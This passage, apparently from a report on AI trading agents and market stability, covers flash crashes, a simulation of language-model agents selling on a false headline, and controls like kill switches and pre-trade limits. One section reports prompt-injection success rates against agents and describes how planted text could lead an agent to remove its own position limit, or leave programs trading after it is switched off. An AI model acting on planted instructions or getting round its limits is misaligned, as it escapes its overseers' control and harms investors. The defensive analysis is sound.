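|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.5 | 4% |
| Agents hold $900 million | 0.9 | 20% |
| Agents hold $900 million, but a quarter of the money buys when the price falls | 0.45 | 3.6% |
| $25 million of selling is enough to lower the price by 1% | 0.8 | 10% |
| Agents have ten times leverage | 1.1 | No limit within the formula |

If firms raise their agents' capital by 80% and leverage stays the same, the agents' holdings grow from $500 million to $900 million. The same 2% shock then does five times as much damage, even though no agent has changed how it trades. A firm cannot see this danger in its own results, because g depends on what all the firms hold together.

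In a real market, g changes as the price falls. Investors who think the stock has become cheap start buying, which lowers g. Market makers tend to post fewer orders when prices swing, which raises g. In May 2010, market makers and other buyers withdrew very quickly.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On May 6, 2010, US shares had been falling all day amid worries about government debt in Europe when the price of the E-mini collapsed. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, and its price usually moves slightly before the shares do. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, investigated with the SEC. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* traces the crash to one very large order.

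| Time (New York) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency firms, which had been buying, start to sell as well, and the E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency firms trade 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, and end up with only about 200 more than they started with. The price falls another 1.7% |
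| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange automatically pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price soon starts to rise |
| 2:46 to 2:50 | Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, go from $39.98 to one cent and back to $39.51 |
| 2:55 | The E-mini is back at its level from before the crash |
| 3:00 | Most individual shares have largely recovered |

The selling program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When high-frequency firms began passing contracts back and forth, volume jumped and the program sold faster, although there were few real buyers. At the low, buyers' orders for the E-mini (D in the formula) had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

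Many firms that normally traded individual shares stopped when they saw such extreme price moves. Sell orders then reached placeholder quotes, which market makers had posted at prices like one cent and never expected to honour. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the shares' prices moments earlier.

CME, which runs the futures exchange, objected to the blame placed on its customer, noting that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. It also argued that its market had held up better than the stock market. At the height of the crash, the E-mini's price range within a minute was as little as a fifth of that of a fund tracking the same index. CME had an obvious interest in making these arguments, and volume is a poor guide to how much selling a market can absorb when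 firms are reselling the same contracts to each other.

In 2015 the US government also blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large sell orders he did not intend to execute. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, checked this against every change in the E-mini order book, recorded to the millisecond. Sell orders had piled up in the hour before the crash, but they were far from the current price, and imbalances that deep in the book had almost no relation to later price moves. They concluded that Sarao very probably did not cause the crash, and that the large selling program, on a day when traders were already nervous, was enough to explain it. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but his plea does not establish what effect, if any, his orders had on the price.

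Researchers have also asked why so little buying offset the program's sales. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that high-frequency firms kept trading in their usual pattern as prices fell, which is evidence that they did not panic. In another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen present suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down. Arbitrageurs normally buy futures when futures are cheaper than the matching shares, so someone selling futures also benefits from demand for shares. Without arbitrageurs, Waddell & Reed had to rely on demand within the futures market alone.

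It is also unclear why the crash stopped. The usual explanation is that the five-second pause gave buyers time to return. But Aldrich and colleagues found that a public data feed had been reporting trades in the main S&P 500 fund with a growing delay since about the start of the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to mark the trades as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices they saw. The heavy trading could equally have caused the delay, and the researchers called their evidence on this point preliminary.

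According to the official account, which is still the best supported, one seller used a simple program that ignored the price when buyers were already scarce that day. The crash did not require bad intent or faulty code.

### Three models and one false headline

Language models had no part in the 2010 crash. To study what they might do in a crash, Wang and Saxena measured how three models trade, then simulated a market with agents that traded the same way.

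The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each managed 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or Exxon and answered 324 requests for an order. The requests varied the price change over the last five minutes, from −6% to +6%, and whether the position was new or already down 3%. Half also included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. Without the report, the models differed:

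- Luna never traded on price changes alone.
- DeepSeek sold after large falls if its position was already losing money, in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6%.
- Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

The researchers also tested the models on four real hoaxes. One was a fake press release from 2000 that had cut the value of Emulex, a technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. All three models sold every time they were shown it. Another was a 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account that falsely reported explosions at the White House. Luna usually held its shares and replied that the news needed confirmation. When the tweet named Barack Obama, Gemini often recognised the hoax and sold in 28% of cases. When the researchers changed the name to "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases. Its earlier caution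 apparently came from remembering the event rather than judging the claim, so it would not help with a new hoax.

### How the simulated market works

The simulation covers one hour of trading in a single stock worth $100. Each agent holds 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes, which is how long TradingAgents needs to make one. The agents decide at staggered times. Each agent buys or sells with the probabilities measured for its model. If it sells, it sells all its shares in one order.

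Value traders take the other side, buying 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. Their buying mostly determines how far the price falls. If someone sells 200 shares a second, the price settles around $97.50, where value traders buy shares as fast as they are being sold. In the simulation, selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes (200 a second) does lower the price by 2.6%. Selling 220,000 over five minutes (733 a second) lowers it by 9.2%, about as much as in 2010.

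Four hundred agents together hold 120,000 shares, the same number the ten-minute program sells, but when they all read the same headline, they sell within about four minutes. Selling that quickly would by itself push the price down by nearly 6%. The average fall was about 9.6%, probably because the orders arrive in blocks of 300 shares and the simulated market becomes thinner as prices swing, so each share sold can lower the price by as much as five times the usual amount.

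Wang and Saxena counted any fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. The headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% with 200, and every run with 300 or more. With 400 agents, every run crashed whichever model the agents used. The agents' owners lost an average of 5.2% compared with holding the shares. Anyone who had bet against the stock before posting the headline would have profited without having to hack any of the agents.

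This result is partly arithmetic, since any group of investors that sold $11 million of such a thinly traded stock in four minutes would crash it. But the experiment also shows that current models do sell, all at once, in response to an unsourced report.

### When agents sell because the price is falling

The headline crash involves little feedback, because the agents sell on the news whatever the price does. The other two tests start with selling by someone else, so any extra fall comes from agents reacting to the price.

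DeepSeek agents made the 2010-sized crash much deeper. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the feedback formula to the average falls, with 9.2% as the first fall.

| DeepSeek agents | Average fall | Implied g |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 0 |
| 200 | 13.8% | 0.33 |
| 400 | 17.3% | 0.47 |
| 800 | 23.7% | 0.61 |

As expected, g increases with the number of agents, but doubling the number of agents does not double g. One likely reason is that an agent that has sold its 300 shares has nothing left to sell.

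The size of the fall also depended heavily on the choice of model. With 400 Gemini agents, the fall was 10.8%. Luna agents did not deepen the fall, because they ignored price changes. But when the researchers gave Luna agents different investor personalities, including a "momentum trader" who follows recent price moves, 400 of them deepened it to 12.7%. An owner can therefore add feedback with one sentence of instructions, even to a model that ignores price changes by default.

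When 400 DeepSeek agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, the fall in price grew from 17.3% to 35.9%, because the agents sold before value traders had time to buy.

Selling can be the right response to bad news, so the researchers also tested a case in which the stock's true value fell by 8%. The 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below that new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had kept the stock.

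### Which controls stopped the simulated crashes

Wang and Saxena then added controls one at a time. An *automatic halt* froze the agents' orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without waiting for a language model. *Hard limits* capped each agent's position at 300 shares and stopped the agent from trading once it had lost 3%. A *second-source rule* let agents act on a headline only if another source confirmed it. The researchers also modelled the pause that US exchanges apply to individual stocks when a price moves too far from its recent average.

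The table shows the average fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | False headline | Ten-minute selling program | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second-source rule | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

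The exchange pause never started in the 300 headline runs, which covered all three models with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average used to trigger the pause fell along with the price. In the 2010-sized crash, trading paused about twice per run, which reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

The second-source rule worked only against the false headline, and in practice a second outlet might copy the first. When the rule failed for half of the 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs.

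Hard limits had very different effects depending on whether they stopped an agent or sold its shares. When a *stop-loss*, an order that sells automatically after a fall of a set size, replaced the 3% limit at the same threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 tests. The first sales pushed other agents past their own 3% limits, and those agents' sales did the same to others. A stop-loss is a sensible precaution for a single investor, but in this market it raised g above 1.

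The automatic halt also produced false alarms. In an hour with no shock, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. A less sensitive trigger reduced these false alarms and still prevented most of the damage.

### How far to trust the simulation

Whether the headline causes a crash depends heavily on the researchers' other assumptions when there are 200 agents, but not much when there are 400. The table shows how often the headline caused a crash when the researchers changed one assumption. All the agents use DeepSeek except where the models are mixed.

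| Assumption changed | Runs that crash with 200 agents | With 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Equal mix of the three models | 92% | 100% |
| Five investor personalities | 4% | 100% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% |
| Only half the agents see the headline | 0% | 100% |
| Each agent sells in four parts | 0% | 100% |
| Agents decide at different intervals, from one to ten minutes | 0% | 13% |

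Varying how often agents made decisions helped most because it spread out their orders, and real agents would probably differ in this way. But with 600 agents, 97% of these runs also crashed.

The most important assumption is that every agent already owns the same stock. In a market five times deeper, it took 1,500 agents to crash the price in every run, which is only about 1% of the agent accounts that Robinhood has reported. But for a real stock, those 1,500 agents would each need to hold about $30,000 of it, read the same headline and use models that react in the same way. That seems far-fetched for a company as large as Microsoft, because buyers stand ready with much more money. It is easier to imagine for a small company that is briefly popular with retail investors.

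Value traders in the simulation also buy at a fixed rate. A real hedge fund that knew the headline was false might buy much faster, though in 2010 many such buyers stayed away.

The researchers checked that their agents behave like the real models by letting Luna decide live for every agent in the ten minutes after the headline, at prices the agents' own selling had already moved. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all 5 with 400, much as before.

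### August 2007

In these simulations, the losses stay in one stock. Losses spread further when the sellers have borrowed money and own other assets, as happened with a group of hedge funds in August 2007.

The funds used computer models to buy hundreds of shares they expected to do well and sell short a similar value of shares they expected to do badly. This strategy is called *market-neutral* because a rise or fall in the whole market should affect both sides about equally. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) describes how these funds lost heavily on Tuesday 7 and Wednesday 8 August, while the overall stock market barely moved. The losses continued on Thursday, and prices partly rebounded on Friday. According to news reports, the funds had lost between 5% and 30% so far that month. Some of the funds had been among the most consistently profitable in the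 industry.

Khandani and Lo think the trouble probably began when a large fund or a bank's trading desk lost money on mortgages or other credit, needed cash quickly, and raised it by closing a portfolio of shares that were easy to sell. This meant selling the shares it owned and buying back the ones it had sold short. Funds with similar models had similar portfolios, so they lost money both on the shares they owned and on the ones they had sold short.

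Suppose a fund with $100 million of capital owns $400 million of shares and has sold short another $400 million. If another fund's sales push the first group down 2% and its purchases push the second group up 2%, the fund loses $16 million, or 16% of its capital. An index of the whole market might not change. To reduce its risk, the fund then closes some of its positions, which causes losses at the next fund with similar positions.

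The funds had made this worse in the years before. As more money went into the strategy, profit on each trade shrank, and funds borrowed more to keep their returns up. Hall fears firms with AI agents will do the same. Few of the funds realised how many others held the same positions. Those that cut their positions during the week also missed part of Friday's rebound.

The funds had independently built similar portfolios by applying well-known methods to the same data. This similarity did little visible harm until one of the funds had to sell.

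The evidence is indirect. The funds did not publish their trades, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy that buys the previous day's worst-performing shares and sells short the best. It lost money that week, as the real funds did. The same strategy had no unusual losses in August 1998, when LTCM was close to failing. One interpretation is that problems in credit markets could spread to ordinary shares by 2007 because the same firms had begun trading both.

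### Market makers and lenders

Market makers also seem to have pulled back. In a follow-up with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of about 805 million trades to simulate a simple market-making strategy. The strategy made money before and after the week of 6 August but lost money during it. They infer that market makers, possibly including high-frequency hedge funds, began to commit less capital on 8 August, when the other funds most needed someone to trade with.

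Pulling back protects a market maker from being left with shares that are losing value. But when many market makers pull back at once, D shrinks and every forced sale does more damage.

Lenders can turn a loss in one market into sales in another. When a fund's positions lose value, its lenders make a *margin call*, a demand for more cash or collateral. A fund that has lost money on small technology shares may meet the call by selling government bonds because they are easier to sell. Lenders may also require larger deposits from all their clients when prices swing, which forces even funds that have lost nothing to sell.

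A bank loses money when it cannot sell a failed fund's collateral for as much as it lent. A bank that has lent a fund $80 million against $100 million of shares is safe until the shares fall by 20%. Suppose the fund fails after a 10% fall, and the bank's own sales lower the average price it gets by another 5%. The bank recovers $85.5 million and loses nothing. If four other banks have lent against the same shares, and all five selling at once lowers the average price by 25% instead of 5%, the bank recovers $67.5 million and loses $12.5 million.

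Something similar happened in March 2021, when Archegos, a private investment firm, could not meet margin calls on large bets on a few shares. Several banks had financed the same positions without knowing their full size. Credit Suisse, one of the slower banks to sell, lost about $5.5 billion.

Humans chose Archegos's bets, and AI agents have caused no comparable loss. Retail agents in ring-fenced accounts that cannot borrow could not cause one. Banks would be exposed mainly through large funds that borrow against positions their agents chose. Very few firms report giving agents that much freedom.

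Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study what could happen if many institutions used the same AI model. In their mathematical model, a fault in the shared AI hits every firm that uses it, so adding more firms does not spread the risk. Harmful events can also trigger one another, and beyond a certain threshold they become self-sustaining, much as a price fall does when g reaches 1. They conclude that only reducing dependence on any single model beforehand can remove the danger, and that monitoring is not enough.

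This seems to conflict with the simulated market, where an automatic halt worked very well, mostly because the two models make different assumptions. Nagaraj and Lee consider harm that nobody can intercept or undo, while Wang and Saxena's halt only had to freeze unexecuted orders. A firm can often stop a trading agent in time but cannot reverse a default. Nagaraj and Lee's numbers are also illustrative, so they are little help in judging how close any real market is to the threshold.

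### Most flash crashes have reversed

The best argument against worrying is the record so far. In 2010 most prices recovered within 20 minutes, and someone who looked only at the opening and closing prices would not have noticed anything unusual. The pound's plunge in October 2016 also largely reversed within minutes. Neither event caused a bank to fail. The turmoil of August 2007 did not either, although the credit losses that probably set it off were an early part of a much larger crisis.

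These recoveries happen because an asset whose price is pushed down by selling alone becomes a bargain, and anyone with cash can profit by buying it. Lenders also usually need hours or days to demand money and seize collateral, so a crash that lasts 20 minutes is over before they act.

A recovery does not help people who sold at the bottom. In the simulated 2010-sized crash, 400 DeepSeek agents sold 66% of their owners' shares at least 5% below value. The price recovered, but the owners ended 6.9% worse off than if they had held on. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades in 2010, but generally let sales at prices 10% or 20% too low stand.

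Automated selling also contributed to a lasting fall in October 1987, when many large investors used *portfolio insurance*, a strategy that sold index futures whenever the market dropped. On 19 October the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%, and it took more than a year to recover that loss. Economists still disagree about how much of the fall portfolio insurance caused. Even so, there was no banking crisis, partly because the Federal Reserve promptly offered banks as much cash as they needed.

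Recovery also depends on timing. The 2010 crash ended about an hour before the stock market closed. If prices had hit their lows at the close, lenders and funds would have used them to value positions overnight, and margin calls could have forced more sales the next morning. Crypto exchanges such as Hyperliquid, where the Alpha Arena models traded, allow even less time because they automatically close a leveraged position when its losses use up too much of the deposit. A price fall lasting a few minutes is then enough to cause the forced sales that raise g.

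## Limits, kill switches and trading halts

Firms, brokers and exchanges can interrupt an agent's trading at several points. The table lists the main controls in the order they apply to a trade.

| Control | What triggers it | How fast it acts | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The model's own judgement | At the model's speed | Whatever the model decides not to do |
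| Staged mandate | A review, a loss or a change of model | Days to months | Growth in the agent's capital |
| Pre-trade check | An order over a limit on size, price or exposure | Before the order leaves the firm | That order |
| Loss limit | Losses reaching a set amount | At once, if automatic | The agent's new trades |
| Kill switch | A person's decision or an alarm | Seconds, once someone decides | All unexecuted orders |
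| Single-stock pause | A price stuck at its limit | 15 seconds | Trading in that stock |
| Market-wide halt | A large fall in the S&P 500 | At once | Trading in all US shares |

### Instructions to the agent

The easiest control to add is an instruction in the prompt, such as "never put more than 2% of the portfolio into a new position". The model usually follows it, but everything else the model reads, including the news and any text an attacker has planted, can affect whether it does.

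A limit outside the model is ordinary code that compares two numbers. If an agent running a $1 million portfolio orders $50,000 of a new stock and the limit is $20,000, the code rejects the order. The code doesn't use the agent's reasons for the order, so a headline that influences the agent can't change the result.

Wang and Saxena cite tests in which attackers hid instructions in material that AI agents read. These attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. More adaptive attacks succeeded 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. The tests used general-purpose agents, and developers have since released newer models, but the results are a good reason not to rely on a prompt alone.

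Code can only check what it can measure, such as the size of a trade. If an agent acts on a false headline and buys $15,000 of the stock, it is still within the 2% limit.

The limit also has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. ContestTrade, an open-source trading system, runs code written by its model on the same computer as the rest of the program, with no isolation. If the owner kept a position limit in that program, a planted headline could in principle lead the model to write code that removed the limit.

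Published designs mostly leave such limits out. Wang and Saxena had two experts rate 15 of them on how well they would cope with a crash or an attack. No design earned full credit on any of these five measures:

| Measure | Designs with partial credit | Designs with no credit |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning of a crash | 5 | 10 |
| Fast reaction to a shock | 3 | 12 |
| Limits on losses | 6 | 9 |
| Recovery after a crash | 7 | 8 |
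| Checks on where news comes from | 8 | 7 |

None of the 15 papers describes a halt that bypasses the model. TradingAgents, for instance, has a risk team that can overrule a trade, but the team is made up of language models that debate before deciding.

A paper may omit a control that the software has, so the researchers also examined the code of the seven designs that had released theirs. None enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is a field that the model fills in on its own report. FinAgent's code contains a stop-loss strategy but never calls it, and QuantAgent's release lacks the risk agent and stop-loss that its paper describes.

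None of the seven releases can send an order to a broker, so whoever connects one to a real account could add the limits then. But more than 100,000 people have bookmarked TradingAgents on the code-sharing site GitHub, and some of its users will probably assume it already has these limits.

### Staged mandates

A staged mandate starts an agent with little capital and sets conditions in advance for giving it more or taking some away. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires investment firms to set starting limits before they deploy a trading algorithm. The limits cover how many instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions, and how many exchanges it uses. A person chosen by senior management must approve the algorithm and any substantial update.

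RTS 6 does not specify when a firm may raise these limits. If good results are enough to justify an increase, a firm can double the capital of a losing strategy every six months, as in the earlier example.

A firm can prevent this with a ceiling that ignores the track record:

maximum mandate = (loss budget − net loss so far) / worst-case loss

The loss budget is the most the firm is prepared to lose on the agent. The net loss so far counts as zero while the agent is in profit, so profits never raise the ceiling. The worst-case loss is the fraction of the mandate that the agent could lose before anyone could stop it, and it comes from stress tests rather than from the agent's results.

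Suppose a firm sets a budget of $6 million and a worst-case loss of 60%, which gives a ceiling of $10 million. Below that ceiling it adopts these rules:

- The agent starts with $1 million and can move up to $2.5 million, $5 million and then $10 million.
- It moves up only after six months at one stage without breaching a limit.
- A 5% drawdown moves it down a stage.
- A new underlying model sends it back to $1 million.

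The next table applies both approaches to the earlier strategy, which gains 1% in most months and occasionally loses 60%.

| Half-year | Cost of a bad month if capital doubles | Cost of a bad month under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6 million | $0.6 million |
| 2 | $12 million | $1.5 million |
| 3 | $24 million | $3 million |
| 4 | $48 million | $6 million |
| 5 | $96 million | $6 million |

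After two good years, the firm with the ceiling has earned about $1.1 million instead of $9 million. A bad month then leaves it $4.9 million down overall, and the formula limits the agent to about $1.9 million from then on. Whatever the sequence of gains and losses, the firm's net loss cannot exceed $6 million unless the worst-case figure is wrong.

That figure may well be wrong. If the agent could lose 90%, a bad month at the top stage would cost $9 million. For an agent that only buys shares and cannot borrow, the firm can safely assume a 100% loss, which lowers the ceiling to $6 million. With borrowed money, no assumed percentage is safe, because losses can exceed the capital. A firm with 20 agents also needs one budget for all of them, since agents that trade alike could each lose $6 million in the same week.

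The rule also limits profits. An agent that really can earn 12% a year will make no more than $1.2 million a year on a $10 million budget. Its managers will want a bigger budget, so someone whose pay doesn't depend on the agent's profits should decide whether to grant it.

### Checks before an order leaves the firm

The US Market Access Rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), which Knight Capital broke in 2012, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. A broker must have controls that reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject apparent duplicates and orders with implausible prices or sizes. The broker must generally keep exclusive control of these checks, so customers cannot loosen them for their own agents. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

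The rule sets no dollar amounts. SEC staff say in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that each broker should use "reasonable business judgment" and be ready to show how its threshold meaningfully limits its exposure. FINRA, the private body that oversees US brokers, found that some firms had set unreasonable thresholds, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*.

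RTS 6 is more specific about the types of check, though it also leaves the numbers to each firm. It requires four checks on every order:

- a price collar, which blocks orders too far from a set price;
- a maximum value for each order;
- a maximum number of shares or contracts for each order;
- a maximum number of messages to the exchange.

The European Commission also requires a throttle that counts how often a strategy has run. After a set number of runs, the system switches off until a designated staff member turns it back on. A low enough limit would have stopped Knight's router early.

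An agent can easily get around a limit on single orders by sending many of them. If the maximum is $250,000, it can send 80 orders of $249,000 each and buy nearly $20 million of a stock. Firms therefore also need a limit on the total, and RTS 6 requires them to count every order against their limits as soon as they send it.

The US rule applies to share orders from AI agents just as it does to orders people type. It does not cover futures, and crypto exchanges like the one that hosted Alpha Arena generally fall outside it. The financial limits also protect the broker more than the customer. An agent can lose all of the $1,000 in an account that cannot borrow without coming near the broker's credit threshold.

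### Citigroup's 711 warnings

A check that a person can dismiss is much weaker than one that blocks the order. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed that figure into the field for the number of units. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies, more than 7,000 times the intended amount.

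At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up showed the trader 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms, says 65 were *hard blocks*, which a trader cannot override. The other 646 were *soft blocks*, and the trader dismissed them all. A second pop-up showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

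| What happened to the order | Value stopped | Value left |
|---|---|---|
| Trader enters the order | | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order-entry system | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Blocks in the trading algorithm's system | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Suspensions while the order was trading | $163 billion | $26 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed and cancelled the rest at 9:10. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The loss could have been far larger if the algorithm had not been set to spread its sales over the whole day.

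Nobody monitoring the trades warned the trader. One team was on leave, and the desk covering for it failed to act on 284 alerts. Another team's system had filtered out all but eight alerts, and the team emailed about those eight 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. Meanwhile, the firm was checking newswires to find out why prices had fallen.

A hard limit on total order value would have blocked the entire $444 billion order. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, but its London desk had only a $2 billion limit on each stock, which Citigroup later cut to $250 million. The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

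An AI agent would read all 711 warnings, but if it can dismiss them, the system that made the mistake also decides whether it was a mistake. RTS 6 lets a firm release a blocked order only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk team verifies it and a designated person authorises it.

ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, published guidance in 2026 on pre-trade controls, where national supervisors' practices had diverged. The guidance draws partly on a review of those controls after the May 2022 crash in Nordic markets, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*.

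### Loss limits

A loss limit stops an agent that is losing money on normal orders. Neither the US rule nor RTS 6 sets a percentage for this limit. RTS 6 requires firms to set market-risk limits based on their capital, strategy, experience and reliance on outside vendors, and to be able to calculate their exposure in real time.

The limit should use prices from the broker or exchange, as Wang and Saxena recommend, because an attacker may have corrupted the data the agent reads.

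Leverage makes it hard to choose a loss limit. At five times leverage, a 2% fall in the price costs 10% of the capital. If the stock's daily volatility is 2% and its moves follow a bell curve, a fall of at least that size happens on about one day in six. A 10% limit would therefore stop a sound strategy every week or two. Doubling the limit to 20% would make these false alarms much rarer, but a failing strategy would lose twice as much before it was stopped.

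Loss limits also take effect only after a loss. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, the false headline still caused a crash in 6% of runs when limits stopped each agent after a 3% loss, because the agents had sold before any of them was losing money. Selling an agent's shares, rather than just stopping it from trading, made crashes far worse in the same simulation.

### Kill switches

RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange it uses. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a single decision must be enough to cancel the orders, though the firm does not need one button for all its systems. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order, so that it can stop one agent without stopping everyone else.

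The Market Access Rule does not explicitly require a kill switch. A US broker could partly replicate one by cutting an agent's credit threshold to zero, which would block new orders but leave existing ones at the exchange.

Someone usually has to decide to use a kill switch. RTS 6 requires firms' monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Knight lost an average of about $850,000 every five seconds.

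Switching off the model may not stop the trading, because any fast program the agent has written and started can keep sending orders. A kill switch therefore has to act on the orders, at a point that all of them pass through. Many banks may not even be able to switch off a model. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by Wolters Kluwer, a business information company, in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures.

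### What it costs to stop

A kill switch cancels orders, but the firm keeps whatever it has already bought. Suppose an agent buys $50 million of shares and starts selling $50 million of index futures to protect against a fall in the market. If someone triggers the kill switch after the agent has sold $10 million of futures, $40 million of the shares are left unprotected. A 2% fall in both the shares and the index would then cost the firm $800,000.

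Citigroup had a small accident of this kind in May 2018. A client wanted it to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so the trades would have cancelled out. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff saw only the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent it again. Citigroup bought 2 million shares with no matching sale, which pushed up the price, and lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The exchange's limit worked as designed, but Citigroup's monitoring system did not link related orders, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority.

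A firm can reduce this risk with a setting that blocks only trades that increase its exposure. The agent in the first example could then finish selling its futures. But letting agents sell what they hold could also allow the mass selling that the halt is meant to prevent, so firms probably also need a setting that blocks all trades. RTS 6 requires a plan for managing leftover positions and a way to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

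When many firms use their kill switches at once, other traders can lose money too, depending on whose agents stop. In the feedback example from the previous section, $40 million of net selling lowered the price by 1%, and each 1% fall led to another 0.5%. If firms that supply half of the buying switch off their agents, $20 million is enough to lower the price by 1%. Each 1% fall then leads to another 1%, so the fall no longer dies out. If the leveraged sellers stop instead, the feedback disappears.

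Wang and Saxena's simulation probably understates the drawbacks of halts, because its value traders never leave the market and freezing the agents therefore removes little liquidity. The researchers did find one drawback: with an automatic halt and hard limits, 400 Gemini agents traded 4.1% of their holdings in a calm hour instead of 9.8%. Much of that drop seems to come from a position cap that kept the agents from buying. Under a looser cap, hard limits did not reduce their trading.

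### Pauses in a single stock

Once an order reaches a US exchange, the LULD Plan (short for "limit up-limit down") prevents it from trading too far from recent prices. The exchanges introduced the plan after the 2010 flash crash. FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility* explains that the permitted range, or band, is a set percentage above and below the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ* gives the percentages:

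| Previous closing price | Large, heavily traded stocks | Other stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less |

If a large stock has averaged $40 over the past five minutes, it can trade only between $38 and $42. If the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes, and the exchange can extend the pause by another five. A person can check a rumour in that time, but TradingAgents can make only one decision.

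A steady fall can fail to trigger the pause, because the average falls along with the price. A stock that drops 1% a minute will be down 18% after 20 minutes, but never more than about 2.5% below its five-minute average. The simulated headline crash never triggered the pause for the same reason.

The bands apply only during regular trading hours, while some agents trade around the clock. Exchanges expect to start overnight trading in US shares on 6 December 2026. The SEC (2026) has approved bands for overnight trading, which will cover 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., according to FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading*. The early-morning and evening sessions would still have no bands.

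The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires each trading venue to make its members operate kill switches and to set out its own mechanisms for managing volatility. EU law sets no common percentage thresholds for those volatility mechanisms.

### Market-wide halts

The last control halts trading in all US shares when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close. According to the exam-preparation site CertFuel, a fall of 7% or 13% pauses trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens after 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

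The 2010 flash crash did not trigger the trading halt in force at the time. The S&P 500 fell more than 8% at its lowest point, so the same fall would trigger today's halt.

A market-wide halt is triggered by a fall in the index, so a crash in one company is unlikely to set it off. If a stock that makes up 1% of the index loses half its value, the index falls by only 0.5%. The halt also works the same way whether the fall was caused by an economic shock or a fault in a widely used AI model. The Bank of England is considering whether markets need a separate switch for AI faults, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

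### Do halts calm markets?

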